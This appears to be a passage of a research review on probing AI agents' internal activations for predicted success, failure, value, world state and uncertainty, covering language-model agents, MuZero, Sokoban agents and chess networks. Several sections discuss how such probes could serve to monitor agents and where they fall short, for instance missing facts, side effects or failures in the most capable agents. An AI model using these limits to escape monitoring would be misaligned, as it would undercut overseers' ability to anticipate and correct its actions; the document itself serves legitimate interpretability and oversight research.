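| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

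When they repeated this on MATH500 in each of four early layers, accuracy averaged 20.3%, compared with 74.6% after ablating random neurons.

The model clearly needs these neurons for reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that it needs them as an estimate of success. They may serve some other function that long solutions depend on. Small errors can add up over the many steps of a solution, while a factual answer is only a few words long. Xu and colleagues call the results preliminary and mention that some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations, and that a probe trained on other solutions might select different neurons.

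### Prediction errors

Value can change as a solution develops. The prediction error of a step is the difference between the value after it and the value before it:

δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})

At the end of the solution, the actual reward replaces V(s_t). The discount factor γ was almost exactly 1, so the example below leaves it out.

Suppose the problem is to find the price of a $150 coat after a 20% discount and then a further 10% off the reduced price. The correct answer is $108. With invented numbers, one attempt might go like this:

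| Step written | Correct completions from here | Value | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | – |
| 20% off 150 leaves 120 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| A further 10% is 15 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| 120 − 15 = 105 | Finished, wrong | 0 | −0.2 |

The mistake is in the second step, which takes 10% of the original price. The value doesn't fall to zero there because the model corrects the mistake in two of the ten completions.

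The three errors add up to −0.6, the final reward minus the starting value. When γ is 1, the errors in any attempt add up to this difference. The starting value is the same for every attempt at the problem, so it measures how hard the problem is for this model. The prediction errors measure how a particular attempt departs from that starting value.

Xu and colleagues split solutions into paragraphs, estimated the value at each paragraph break by completing the solution repeatedly from there, and trained a probe to predict the errors. They then pruned the probe's inputs as before and called those that remained dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. They used only steps with an error above 0.3 or below −0.3, which would leave only the mistake in the example. The correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged a modest 0.28 across the layers of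 one model.

In a more useful test, the model wrote four candidates for each next paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. The candidates all continue the same solution, so knowing that the problem is hard doesn't help choose between them. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random, so the probe picks up something about the paragraph itself.

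### Hard tasks and failing runs

Software agents are a harder case because a run may take dozens of turns. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured how much of a probe's success at predicting failure comes from recognising hard tasks.

They begin with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, using no information about the run itself. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly. In the other 18, both runs come from the same task, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.90, although the predictor can't distinguish failed from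 successful runs of the same task.

In general,

AUC_pooled = w · AUC_within + (1 − w) · AUC_across

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and agent. In the example w is 18%, but with hundreds of tasks it becomes tiny. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was below 0.07%, so the pooled score contained almost no information about individual runs. On one collection of about 80,000 runs, a predictor that used only failure rates had a pooled AUC of 0.945 and a within-task AUC of exactly 0.5.

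To test activations, they used recorded runs of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which each model attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. They cut each run after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns and trained linear probes on the last token's activations at four depths in the network. They put all attempts at a task in the same fold so that no task appeared in both training and testing, but the probes could still learn what hard tasks look like. As a baseline, they trained a length-only predictor on the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns.

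Within a task, the probes had an average AUC of 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. Only one setting was statistically significant, for Qwen, at 0.551. In the pooled comparison for Laguna, the length baseline beat the best probe at every cut, by 0.03 to 0.09, although the baseline's within-task score was only about 0.50.

The probing method worked, because it scored perfectly on an artificial feature that contained the outcome. The Laguna data were probably enough to detect a within-task AUC of about 0.55 or more, but an AUC of 0.53 remains possible.

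The activations may still contain an estimate of value. Early in a run, most of what will decide the outcome hasn't happened yet, so the true value may be nearly the same in every attempt at a task. Even a perfect reading of it would then score close to 0.5 within that task. The signal seems to grow as a run develops. With predictors that read the run's text and actions, the within-task AUC for a fixed set of Llama runs rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. The AUC was also lower for more capable agents. Among 17 models, it was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to monitor the best current agents this way.

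Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs to see when stopping bad ones early would save enough computing to solve more tasks. For Laguna, this required a within-task AUC of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

### The same problem in written reasoning

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in a model solving maths problems. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a solution. Its pooled AUC was 0.849, but its within-problem AUC was 0.496 on 22 problems with 256 attempts each. A probe trained on differences between attempts reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the remaining signal came from three problems where failures were rare. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

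*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe gave the wrong solutions a higher average error score in all four standard models listed, though the difference was small in one and each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems. There was no significant difference in a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The main probe also reads the end of a finished solution, so it may be detecting a mistake the model has already written.

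When Yuan and colleagues used their probe to choose among 12 solutions, it got 62% of problems right with one model and 70% with another, compared with 56% and 72% for random choice and 75% with both models for taking the most common answer. Xu and colleagues' prediction-error probe did better at choosing between candidates, perhaps because of its labels. They trained it on changes within a solution, while Yuan and colleagues trained on one attempt at each of 100 problems, so their probe could learn a lot from differences between problems.

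### Errors in tool calls

Some detectors look for a particular mistake instead of overall failure. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, built detectors for three such mistakes: calling a tool when none applies, failing to call one that is needed, and calling the right tool with wrong arguments. They tested six models.

| Mistake | When the detector reads it | AUC | Fewest neurons needed |
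|---|---|---|---|
| Needless call | Before the model writes | 0.91–1.00 | 2–16 |
| Missing call | Before the model writes | 0.90–1.00 | 1–2 |
| Wrong arguments | After the call is written, before it runs | 0.86–0.90 | About 128 |

The labels make the high scores for detecting needless and missing calls less impressive. In the tests for needless calls, no prompt had a suitable tool, so any tool call was a mistake. In the tests for missing calls, every prompt needed a tool, so a mistake meant not calling one. Both detectors therefore read the model's next action. Ke and colleagues also ran each prompt eight times and kept only those with the same result every time. This excludes prompts that only sometimes lead to a mistake, so the detectors measure whether a prompt consistently leads to one.

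The detector for wrong arguments does judge individual calls, but the dataset a call comes from partly predicts whether it is wrong. For Qwen3-4B, 10% of the calls from one dataset were wrong, compared with 37% and 49% from the other two. The published counts imply that a predictor using only the source dataset would have an AUC of about 0.71. The detector reached 0.89, so it uses more than the source. However, its labels come from comparing the arguments with a reference answer, not from what happened when the call ran.

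Ke and colleagues also report that, with about 3% or more of the neurons as input, random sets of neurons detected mistakes almost as well as selected sets of the same size. The same caution applies to the value neurons, because pruning shows only that a few neurons are enough for a probe, not that the others lack the information.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used a measure that needs no examples of errors. For each tool, they averaged the model's activations at the end of a few requests that call for it. They then compared a new request's activations, h, with these averages. If v₁ and v₂ are the two closest, the measure is

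gap = similarity(h, v₁) − similarity(h, v₂)

A small gap means the request looks almost equally suited to two tools. The gap, measured before the model wrote anything, predicted wrong calls with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.78 on four models, though each model made only 13 to 61 errors. A simpler measure, the difference in probability between the first tokens of the two most likely tool names, did worse on three of the four. Comparing the probabilities of the full names worked about as well as the gap but took more computation. The conference abstract of an earlier version, also titled *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, reports that two Gemma models made 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls on the requests with the smallest gaps as on those with the largest.

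The gap seems to reflect doubt about which tool to use, but it could also reflect an ambiguous request. Wu and colleagues found that a separate network given only the request could identify the right tool about as well as the model's activations could.

### A hard task, a doubtful step or a bad result?

A signal that predicts failure might reflect knowledge that the task is hard, doubt about the chosen step, or a forecast of what that step will lead to. Comparing attempts at the same task rules out task difficulty. To separate doubt from a forecast, a researcher needs cases where the agent confidently chose a wrong step.

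Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a settings file that it treats as unused, although a script it read earlier loads that file. The agent assigns the deletion a high probability, and the program then fails. A measure of the agent's doubt would miss this failure, but a forecast of the result would flag it. Researchers could collect such cases by finding steps that the agent strongly prefers but that lower its success rate over repeated completions.

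Yuan and colleagues come close to running this test. In 65% of wrong solutions, the model stated high confidence while the probe predicted an error. But the same pattern would appear if the model were overconfident on hard problems and the probe detected only their difficulty.

On this evidence, an early probe for success mostly measures difficulty, and the gap between tools measures doubt at most. The prediction-error probe is the best candidate for a forecast. In the same search over candidate paragraphs, choosing by the probabilities the model gave its own words produced accuracies of 64% to 66%, no better than random choice, so the probe's advantage doesn't seem to come from that simple kind of doubt.

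## How can predicted reward be told apart from the predicted state of the world?

An agent that can estimate its future reward may not need to predict anything else. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. Each state contributes its probability multiplied by the total of the reward for reaching it and the discounted value of what follows. To calculate the sum this way, an agent would have to predict the next states. But a network can also learn to output Q, or just a preference between actions, directly from its observations, without representing the next states anywhere in its activations.

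### Two doors with the same value

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway. The left door leads to a kitchen and the right door to a library, each holding one coin. A back door leads half the time to an attic with two coins and half the time to an empty cellar. Each coin is worth a reward of 1, and the game ends when the agent enters a room.

| Door | Next state | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
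| Left | Kitchen | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Right | Library | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Back | Attic or cellar | ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 | 1 |

Someone who knows the rooms and their coins can calculate the value, but nobody can work out which room the agent would enter from the value alone.

A researcher can still mistake value for a predicted outcome. Suppose the agent gets a coin whenever it is in the kitchen, and never anywhere else. A probe trained to detect whether the agent will be in the kitchen would then succeed even if the network represents only whether the agent will get a coin, perhaps in value neurons like those Xu and colleagues found in language models.

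### Models that only have to get value right

Some researchers argue that an agent's simulator should ignore whatever doesn't affect value. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise using the Bellman operator, a standard step in calculating value:

B[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state, A is an action drawn from some policy, and S′ is the next state according to the model. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and functions if this step gives the same result with both models for every policy and function in the set.

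A model of the hallway might swap the rooms, so that the left door leads to the library. This false model is value equivalent to the true one if every function in the set gives the kitchen and the library the same number. Adding a function that gives the rooms different numbers rules it out. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the set grows, until only the true model is left.

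A single value function only weakly constrains the transition probabilities. The earlier environment, with 20 states and five actions, has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Getting one value function right fixes one weighted sum of these probabilities for each of the 100 pairs of state and action, so up to 1,800 of them remain free. This fits the theorem about general agents, in which an agent's choices across a wide variety of goals reveal the whole transition function.

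Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, went further by requiring a model to be right only about the true value functions of policies. Several different models can meet this requirement, even when it covers every possible policy. Such a model can predict anything about parts of the state that never affect value, such as the background of an image, and planning with it still finds an optimal policy.

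### What MuZero's simulator contains

MuZero is a good test case because its simulator is trained to predict rewards, values and the results of MuZero's own search, but not the next observation. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, and compared the simulator's predicted rewards for a sequence of actions with the real ones.

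The predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own behaviour. Errors were also larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. He and colleagues also ran a search with the simulator but without guidance from MuZero's policy. This partly worked in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in the other two games. MuZero's policy normally steers the search toward actions for which the simulator is more accurate.

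So MuZero's simulator is not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data. It is also least reliable about the actions MuZero rejects, whose consequences an overseer may particularly want to know.

These tests measured predicted reward. To look for predicted states, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder to turn MuZero's internal states back into boards and screens. In Go and Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), the decoded boards were accurate for current positions and a few imagined moves ahead, but blurry beyond that. The decoded Atari screens were worse, and the ball in Breakout was often missing.

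However, Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero, so training pushed the network to keep the information the decoder needed. The clear boards therefore don't show that a MuZero trained without the decoder would keep that information. MuZero played about as well with the decoder as without it. In Breakout, giving the decoder less weight in training made most of the decoded images wrong, with no clear effect on the score.

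The ball is missing from the decoded screen, but the network probably represents it in some form, since an agent can hardly play Breakout well without tracking it. The ball covers few pixels, so a decoder that omits it loses little accuracy. Decoding the screen can therefore miss details that are small but important to the game, and so to the predicted value.

In Gomoku, MuZero's predicted value can be correct even when the board decoded from its internal state is blurry. Its search often continues past the end of the game. In one such line, Black has already won when White also completes five in a row, which could not happen in a real game. The decoded board is blurry, but the value still correctly favours Black. Over 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end. The decoder may just be poor at reconstructing impossible boards, but MuZero clearly retained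 information about the winner even when the decoded board was unreadable.

### The blue square

Chung and colleagues tested two forecasts in Sokoban. One of them, whether the agent would step on a blue square within five moves, had no bearing on reward. They trained MuZero, a DRC agent, Thinker (which learns how to use its simulator) and IMPALA (which has no simulator and shows no sign of planning) for 25 million steps each.

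For each agent, they trained separate networks to make the forecasts from up to 50,000 recorded steps. These predictors always received the current board and action. Some also received information from inside the agent:

| Agent | Added information | Forecast of five moves | Forecast of reaching the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Its most explored imagined line | Rose from 40% to 87% | Much better |
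| Thinker | All its imagined lines | Similar gain | Much better |
| DRC | Its memory after each internal pass | Moderate gain | No gain |
| IMPALA | Its last convolutional layer | Moderate gain | No gain |

The forecast improved slightly when Chung and colleagues added IMPALA's earlier layers, probably because those layers still encode the paint. This result further supports the suggestion that DRC and IMPALA ignore the paint because it earns no reward.

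But missing paint can't be the whole explanation. The predictor already had the blue square's location from the board, so it only needed the path from the agent. Bush and colleagues could read a DRC agent's path from its activations, square by square. If the predictor could do the same, it should have been able to tell whether the path crossed the blue square, even if the agent ignored the paint.

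There are other possible explanations. DRC's plan is organised by location more than by time, so it may show that the agent will cross a square but not whether it will do so within five moves. The predictor also compressed each set of activations into 128 numbers, which may have lost the exact path. This DRC agent had a tenth of the training of the one Bush and colleagues probed, so its plans may have been less developed.

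The success with MuZero and Thinker may partly reflect an extra training target. Chung and colleagues also trained every simulator to predict the full appearance of the next board, so that it would keep details such as the paint. They report that this did not harm the agents' play. The contrast is therefore partly between networks trained to predict the board and networks trained only on reward, and a standard MuZero, without the extra target, might drop the paint too.

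They also tried predicting DRC and IMPALA from outside, by running each agent forward in a separately trained simulator. This forecast both moves and visits to the blue square better than the plans of MuZero and Thinker did, because the simulator was an almost perfect copy of the game. When they made the simulators less accurate, by shrinking them or adding randomness to the game, forecasts of moves generally worsened more with this method than with the planners' own plans. The results for the blue square were mixed. In an example from the smaller simulator, the blue square disappeared and a box passed through a wall.

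### What a language model keeps when it acts

In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung asked a similar question about language models. In their text task, an agent moves along a row of containers, picking up objects and putting them down until the arrangement matches a target. They sorted the facts about each situation into those needed to predict the next state, those that are enough to determine the value of each action, and those that are enough to determine the best action.

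They then probed each model just before it wrote its next action. The results below are for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the task. This model reached the target 88% of the time. A score of 0 matches random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Fact | Main use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of every container | Predicting later states | 8 |
| The agent's location | Predicting later states and value | 98 |
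| Objects within reach | Value of each action | 91 |
| Next object to handle | Best action | 80 |
| Direction or type of the next step | Best action | 92 |
| Names of the containers | None | 18 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model keeps information that is useful for its goal and drops most other detail, including the detail it would need to predict later states fully.

It may be too strong to say that the network "drops" the objects' locations. Probes could read them almost perfectly, with a score of 96, from the activations on the words that named the objects. A transformer can attend to those words at later steps, so the network still had the information but had not copied it to the place where it chose an action. Someone monitoring the agent with a probe at the moment of decision could therefore miss facts that are readable elsewhere in the same network.

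A variation of the task tested relevance more directly. An object's colour didn't matter in the original version, but in the new one the agent sometimes had to repaint objects, so it needed to know whether a nearby object already had a given colour. The score for this fact was 0 in a model trained on the original task and 38 in a model trained on the new one. Making the fact useful made it partly readable, though this compares two separately trained models.

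Training on less efficient routes, which included random moves, did not make the model keep more general information. The probes tested only present facts and the next action. They show what information the model could use to make predictions, but not whether it predicts the result of an action.

### Networks trained to predict what happens

A network trained to predict observations should be more likely to retain information about the state. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two simulators trained this way, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS is a transformer that predicts tokens encoding parts of the screen. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise.

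In Breakout, linear probes on IRIS explained 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and 58% in its vertical position. For DIAMOND, the figures were 81% and 57%. In Pong, the best probes explained at least 97% of the variation in the ball's position. Probes on a random network and on the raw pixels did worse at predicting the ball's position in Breakout than always guessing the average would. Probes on IRIS and DIAMOND could also read Breakout's paddle position and score almost perfectly, but so could probes on the raw pixels, so those results show little about the simulators.

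This is weaker evidence about prediction than it appears, because Zhang trained the probes to read the current state from single frames, not what would happen next. In IRIS, probes on the part that encodes the current screen already scored 83% for the ball's horizontal position, and probes on the transformer that makes the predictions scored only two points higher.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions, and larger shifts changed its predictions more. But larger shifts in almost any direction might do the same. Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

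The contrast with the blue square is also incomplete. The ball strongly affects reward in both games, so an agent trained only on reward should track it too. A better comparison would add a moving object that doesn't affect the score, then probe both a simulator and a reward-trained agent for the object's next position.

### Later evidence from agents trained on reward

Two studies from 2026 suggest when training on reward will preserve information about the state. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to solve a maze, with the same architecture except for their output layers. One learned the value of each action, using DQN, and the other learned mainly which action to choose, using PPO.

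DQN and PPO both solved the maze but represented it differently. DQN's activations were similar for places that were equivalent in the structure of the task, such as matching points on symmetrical branches, while PPO's were similar for places with the same best action. A third network, which learned values but collected its experience the same way as PPO, resembled DQN. This suggests that the difference comes from what the network learns to output rather than how it gathers data.

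In this maze, structurally equivalent places also have the same value, so DQN may have grouped them by value alone. Whether it grouped them by structure or by value, the network represents two places as similar because the difference between them doesn't matter for its task, just as the kitchen and the library don't differ in value. A probe might still separate the places, since their activations are similar but not identical. Halvagal and colleagues also found both kinds of grouping in language models, depending on how the prompt described the task.

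In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studied the opposite case, in which reward depends on a state that the agent cannot see. At each step a symbol appears, which the agent chooses about half the time and which is otherwise random. Each symbol changes the hidden state by a fixed rule, and the agent earns a reward only if the episode ends in the right state. In one task, the number of 1s has to be even. The agent sees all the symbols, so it could always work out the state, and a network of the same type learned to do this perfectly when it was trained on the correct states.

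High reward usually occurred together with a state the probe could read. When the agent had to keep a count in steps of three, PPO reached 96% of the best possible reward in its better setting, and the state probe was right 34 percentage points more often than always guessing the most common state. The agent rarely earned high reward without a readable state, and more often failed at both. In the tasks where no symbol ever sends two states to the same next state, the probe failed on 86 of 103 held-out examples, and reward was weak in most of those cases too.

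Adding an observation that revealed the state a tenth of the time raised the probe's advantage over guessing from 14 points to 38 on a count in steps of five. Also training the network to predict that observation raised the advantage to 47. More of the improvement therefore came from seeing the state occasionally than from having to predict the observation.

Together with the other results, this suggests that we should expect a reward-trained agent to represent a fact about the world if it has learned to earn reward and needs that fact to do so. We have much less reason to expect it to represent facts that don't affect reward, which may include the side effects that an overseer cares about.

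### An experiment that would separate them

The two doors can serve as a test if the room and the reward vary independently. Suppose a language-model agent plays a text version of the game, with only the left and right doors. A map shows which door leads to the kitchen, and a notice identifies the room that holds the coin. Both change from game to game. The same agent has to learn all the combinations, because the probe might fail on a separately trained agent only because that agent arranges its activations differently.

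The researcher adds a candidate command, "go left" or "go right", as Guo and colleagues did, and trains one linear probe to predict whether the agent would end up in the kitchen. The coin is in the kitchen in all the training games and in the library in the test games.

| What the activations make readable | Coin in kitchen (training) | Coin in library (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reward of the command | 100% | 0% |
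| Only the resulting room | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | Depends on which the probe learned to use |

These results are idealised, but the difference between 0% and 100% would be hard to miss. If the score falls in between, the researcher can train a new probe on an equal mixture of the two pairings, where reward alone predicts the room only half the time. No weighted sum of the command and the map gives the right room either, as with the key that reverses the lock, so if the new probe succeeded, it would mean that the network had combined the two.

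An agent could fail this test and still play perfectly, because it could use the map and the notice to work out which door leads to the reward without representing the room behind it. Games with a coin in both rooms would be a further check, since every command would then have the same value and only the room would differ.

To test what the agent uses, a researcher would look for separate directions for room and reward at the point where the agent chooses a door, then change one at a time. Raising the expected reward of the left door should make the agent more likely to go left wherever the coin is. Changing the predicted room behind the left door from library to kitchen should make it more likely to go left when the coin is in the kitchen and right when the coin is in the library. With coins in both rooms, the change should make no difference. A direction that encoded only reward could not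 reverse the effect when the coin moved, but a direction that encoded the map could, so the probe must still be tested with both commands. Random changes of the same size would serve as a control.

Nobody appears to have published the full experiment, though several studies contain parts of it. Guo and colleagues kept the state fixed while changing the goal, but used those cases to test the agent's choices rather than probes under a reversed pairing of state and reward. Li and colleagues changed whether colour mattered, but in separately trained models. In Chung and colleagues' study, the blue square never carried a reward, so there was no reward to reverse. Allchin measured reward and state separately and edited activations along the state's direction, but the winning states were fixed within each task.

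The household games would be a convenient setting for the full version because the simulator already gives the result of each command, and a researcher can write one goal that requires holding the cup and another that requires putting it down. A probe for "held", trained only under the first goal, should still work under the second if it reads where the cup will be.

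## Can an agent's uncertainty about outcomes be decoded?

After a command in the household games, a cup is either in the agent's hand or it isn't. Many actions have less predictable results, and an overseer may want to know how likely the agent thinks each result is. A single predicted number can leave out these probabilities. In chess, where a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, a position that White wins half the time and loses half the time has the same expected score as a certain draw.

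### Win, draw and loss

Until July 2019, the networks of the chess program Leela Chess Zero estimated only the expected score. Since then they have had a value head with separate outputs for a win, a draw and a loss, as the developers explain in *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). The post compares two drawn games against the program Stockfish. In one, Leela's estimated chance of a draw stayed below 50% until move 50, while Stockfish rated the position as exactly level from move 22. In the other, Leela predicted a draw from early on.

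*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives an example in which the difference matters more. Leela was losing but had built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into. A network from the same family gave the position a 2.2% chance of a win, 76.3% of a draw and 21.5% of a loss. The expected score is 0.40, the same as for a sharp position with 40% wins and 60% losses. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated its own side as winning easily, but the game was drawn.

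In the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, the value head reduces each square's 768 activations to 32, joins those from all 64 squares into a list of 2,048 numbers, and passes it through a small network with three outputs, for win, draw and loss. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the label for each position is the final result of the self-play game it came from, not a probability. Training minimises the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual result. Suppose the network gives the same outputs for a hundred positions, of which 30 led to wins, 60 to draws and 10 to losses. The average loss is lowest when those outputs are 30%, 60% and 10%, so training on individual results moves the outputs towards the frequencies of wins, draws and losses.

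These three numbers don't show what will happen on the board. In another of Monroe and Chalmers' examples, Black can trap a white rook, and the network gives Black a 40.3% chance of winning. Without the white pawn that makes the trap possible, the figure falls to 17.1%, although Black is now a pawn better off. The outputs change substantially, but they don't show that the rook is the reason. A researcher can also get the three probabilities for any candidate move by giving the network the position after it, but then the researcher has applied the transition function and the network has only evaluated the result.

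The probabilities also depend on who is playing. With perfect play, every chess position has a fixed result, but Leela learned its frequencies from games between strong engines. Recent networks give the starting position about a 58% chance of a draw. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes an adjustment for the players' ratings, which widens or narrows the spread of results. It also describes correcting the training labels for blunders that the developers had deliberately introduced into the games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues' *Chessformer* (2026) describes the current architecture, which keeps the three outputs. Its human-imitating version, Maia-3, receives both players' ratings as input, so its estimates can take them into account.

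### Chance, ignorance and indecision

An agent can assign a 70% probability to an outcome for different reasons. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty for an agent that plays arcade games. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, such as the random shape of the next piece in Tetris. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, such as not knowing the rules of the game. Algorithmic uncertainty comes from random numbers that the agent may use to choose its own moves.

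With invented numbers, all three can lead to the same forecast that a door will open:

| Situation | Chance that the door opens | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The handle works 70% of the time, and the agent has learned this | 70% | No amount of further practice |
| The handle works either 90% or 50% of the time, and the agent can't tell which | 70% | More attempts |
| One handle always works and another never does, and the agent will pick the first with 70% probability | 70% | Fixing which handle the agent uses |

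The usual way to separate chance from ignorance is to split the total uncertainty about the outcome Y, where θ is the unknown rate:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

H is entropy, the average of −log p, and I is mutual information. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the rate, and the second is the uncertainty that learning the rate would remove. The total is 0.88 bits in both of the first two rows. All of it is due to chance in the first row. In the second, chance accounts for 0.73 bits (the average of 0.47 for the 90% handle and 1 for the 50% handle) and ignorance of the rate accounts for the other 0.15.

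Probing for the outcome of a stated candidate action removes the uncertainty in the third row, at least for the present move. Without a stated action, the agent's indecision is easy to mistake for uncertainty about the world. For example, when Leela follows two lines of play, part of the uncertainty is about its own first move.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that dividing uncertainty into chance and ignorance gives too few categories for all the quantities researchers want to measure. In chess, for example, an agent that has the full position and the rules lacks no data, and nothing is left to chance, but it can still be unsure because it hasn't calculated far enough. Monroe and Chalmers gave their networks an output for something like this, trained to predict the squared difference between the network's own value estimate and the estimate recorded during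 self-play.

Researchers often define ignorance as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that this definition leaves out some uncertainty that isn't due to chance. No amount of data from the usual source reduces this uncertainty, but one observation of a different kind removes it completely. Similarly, an agent that always takes the left door never learns whether the right door is locked, though it could find out by trying it once. This kind of ignorance is most likely to persist about the actions an agent rejects.

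### How a probe can be calibrated when the agent isn't

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases it rates at 70%, the event happens in about 70%. Training a probe can make it calibrated even if the agent has no beliefs about probability, so the probe's calibration doesn't show that the agent has well-judged beliefs.

Suppose an outcome follows a certain pattern of activations with frequency f, and the probe gives it probability q. The average log loss is

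L(q) = −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = f. A flexible enough probe therefore learns how often the outcome followed each pattern in its training data, regardless of what the pattern represents in the network.

Take an agent whose activations distinguish red doors from blue ones but contain nothing about how often either opens. The researcher records 500 attempts on each colour. The red doors open 350 times and the blue ones 100 times. For the red doors, the probe's average loss depends on its answer as follows:

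| Probe's answer for red | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 1.10 |

Training will lead the probe to answer 70% for red doors and 20% for blue ones. Both answers will be well calibrated on new doors with the same rates. But the probe gets only the colour from the agent, and it learned the probabilities from the researcher's labels.

The same process can hide an agent's mistakes. Suppose a second agent does have an estimate in its activations, a number b, which is 0.9 for red doors and 0.4 for blue ones. This agent is badly overconfident. But a linear probe can learn the rule

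log odds = 4.47b − 3.17

which turns 0.9 into 70% and 0.4 into 20%. A researcher who saw only the probe's output would find excellent calibration and miss the overconfidence.

One precaution is to test the probe on an opening rate that wasn't in its training data. The agent would learn how often doors of five colours open. The researcher would train the probe on four colours, which open 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of the time, and test it on the fifth, which opens 70% of the time. The probe's prediction should be close to 70% if the activations encode the agent's estimates on a common scale, but it would have no basis if they encode only colour. The researcher would also have to vary the size of the reward, because otherwise the probe could succeed by decoding expected reward.

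### A spread of returns

Some agents are designed to learn and output the whole distribution of returns. A return is the total reward, usually discounted, that an agent collects in one run, and value is the average return. In the example environment from *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023), reaching the goal gives a reward of 50 and walking off a cliff gives −100. An agent that does each half the time has a value of −25, ignoring step penalties, though no run ends with a return of −25.

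Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the probabilities of different returns. The usual rule for value relates the average now to the average one step later, and the distributional version relates the whole distributions:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(S′, A′)

Here Z is the random return, r is the next reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. A common method is to divide the possible returns into ranges and train the network to assign each range a probability. Leela's three outputs are a simple example, because a chess game has only three possible returns. Monroe and Chalmers also trained their largest network to assign probabilities to ranges of scores.

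A spread of returns can still differ from a spread of outcomes in the world. Take again the hallway whose doors lead to rooms with coins, and add a side door:

| Door | Next room | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Kitchen | 1 for certain |
| Side | Kitchen or library, equally likely | 1 for certain |
| Back | Attic or cellar, equally likely | 2 or 0, equally likely |

All three doors have a value of 1. A distributional agent can tell the back door from the others, which an agent that predicts only value can't do. But it doesn't need to distinguish the left door from the side door, even though one always leads to the same room and the other leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. In longer games, the return also depends on the agent's later choices, so some of the spread in returns may come from the agent's indecision.

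Researchers have proposed the distribution of returns as a measure of chance, according to *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), but it does not measure ignorance. The paper combines it with other methods that estimate ignorance. One such method trains an ensemble, several networks that learn the same task separately, and treats their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests ensembles and three alternatives for estimating uncertainty about predicted rewards. An ensemble's disagreement is a difference between networks, so a probe on any one of them could miss it.

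### Where the correct probabilities are known

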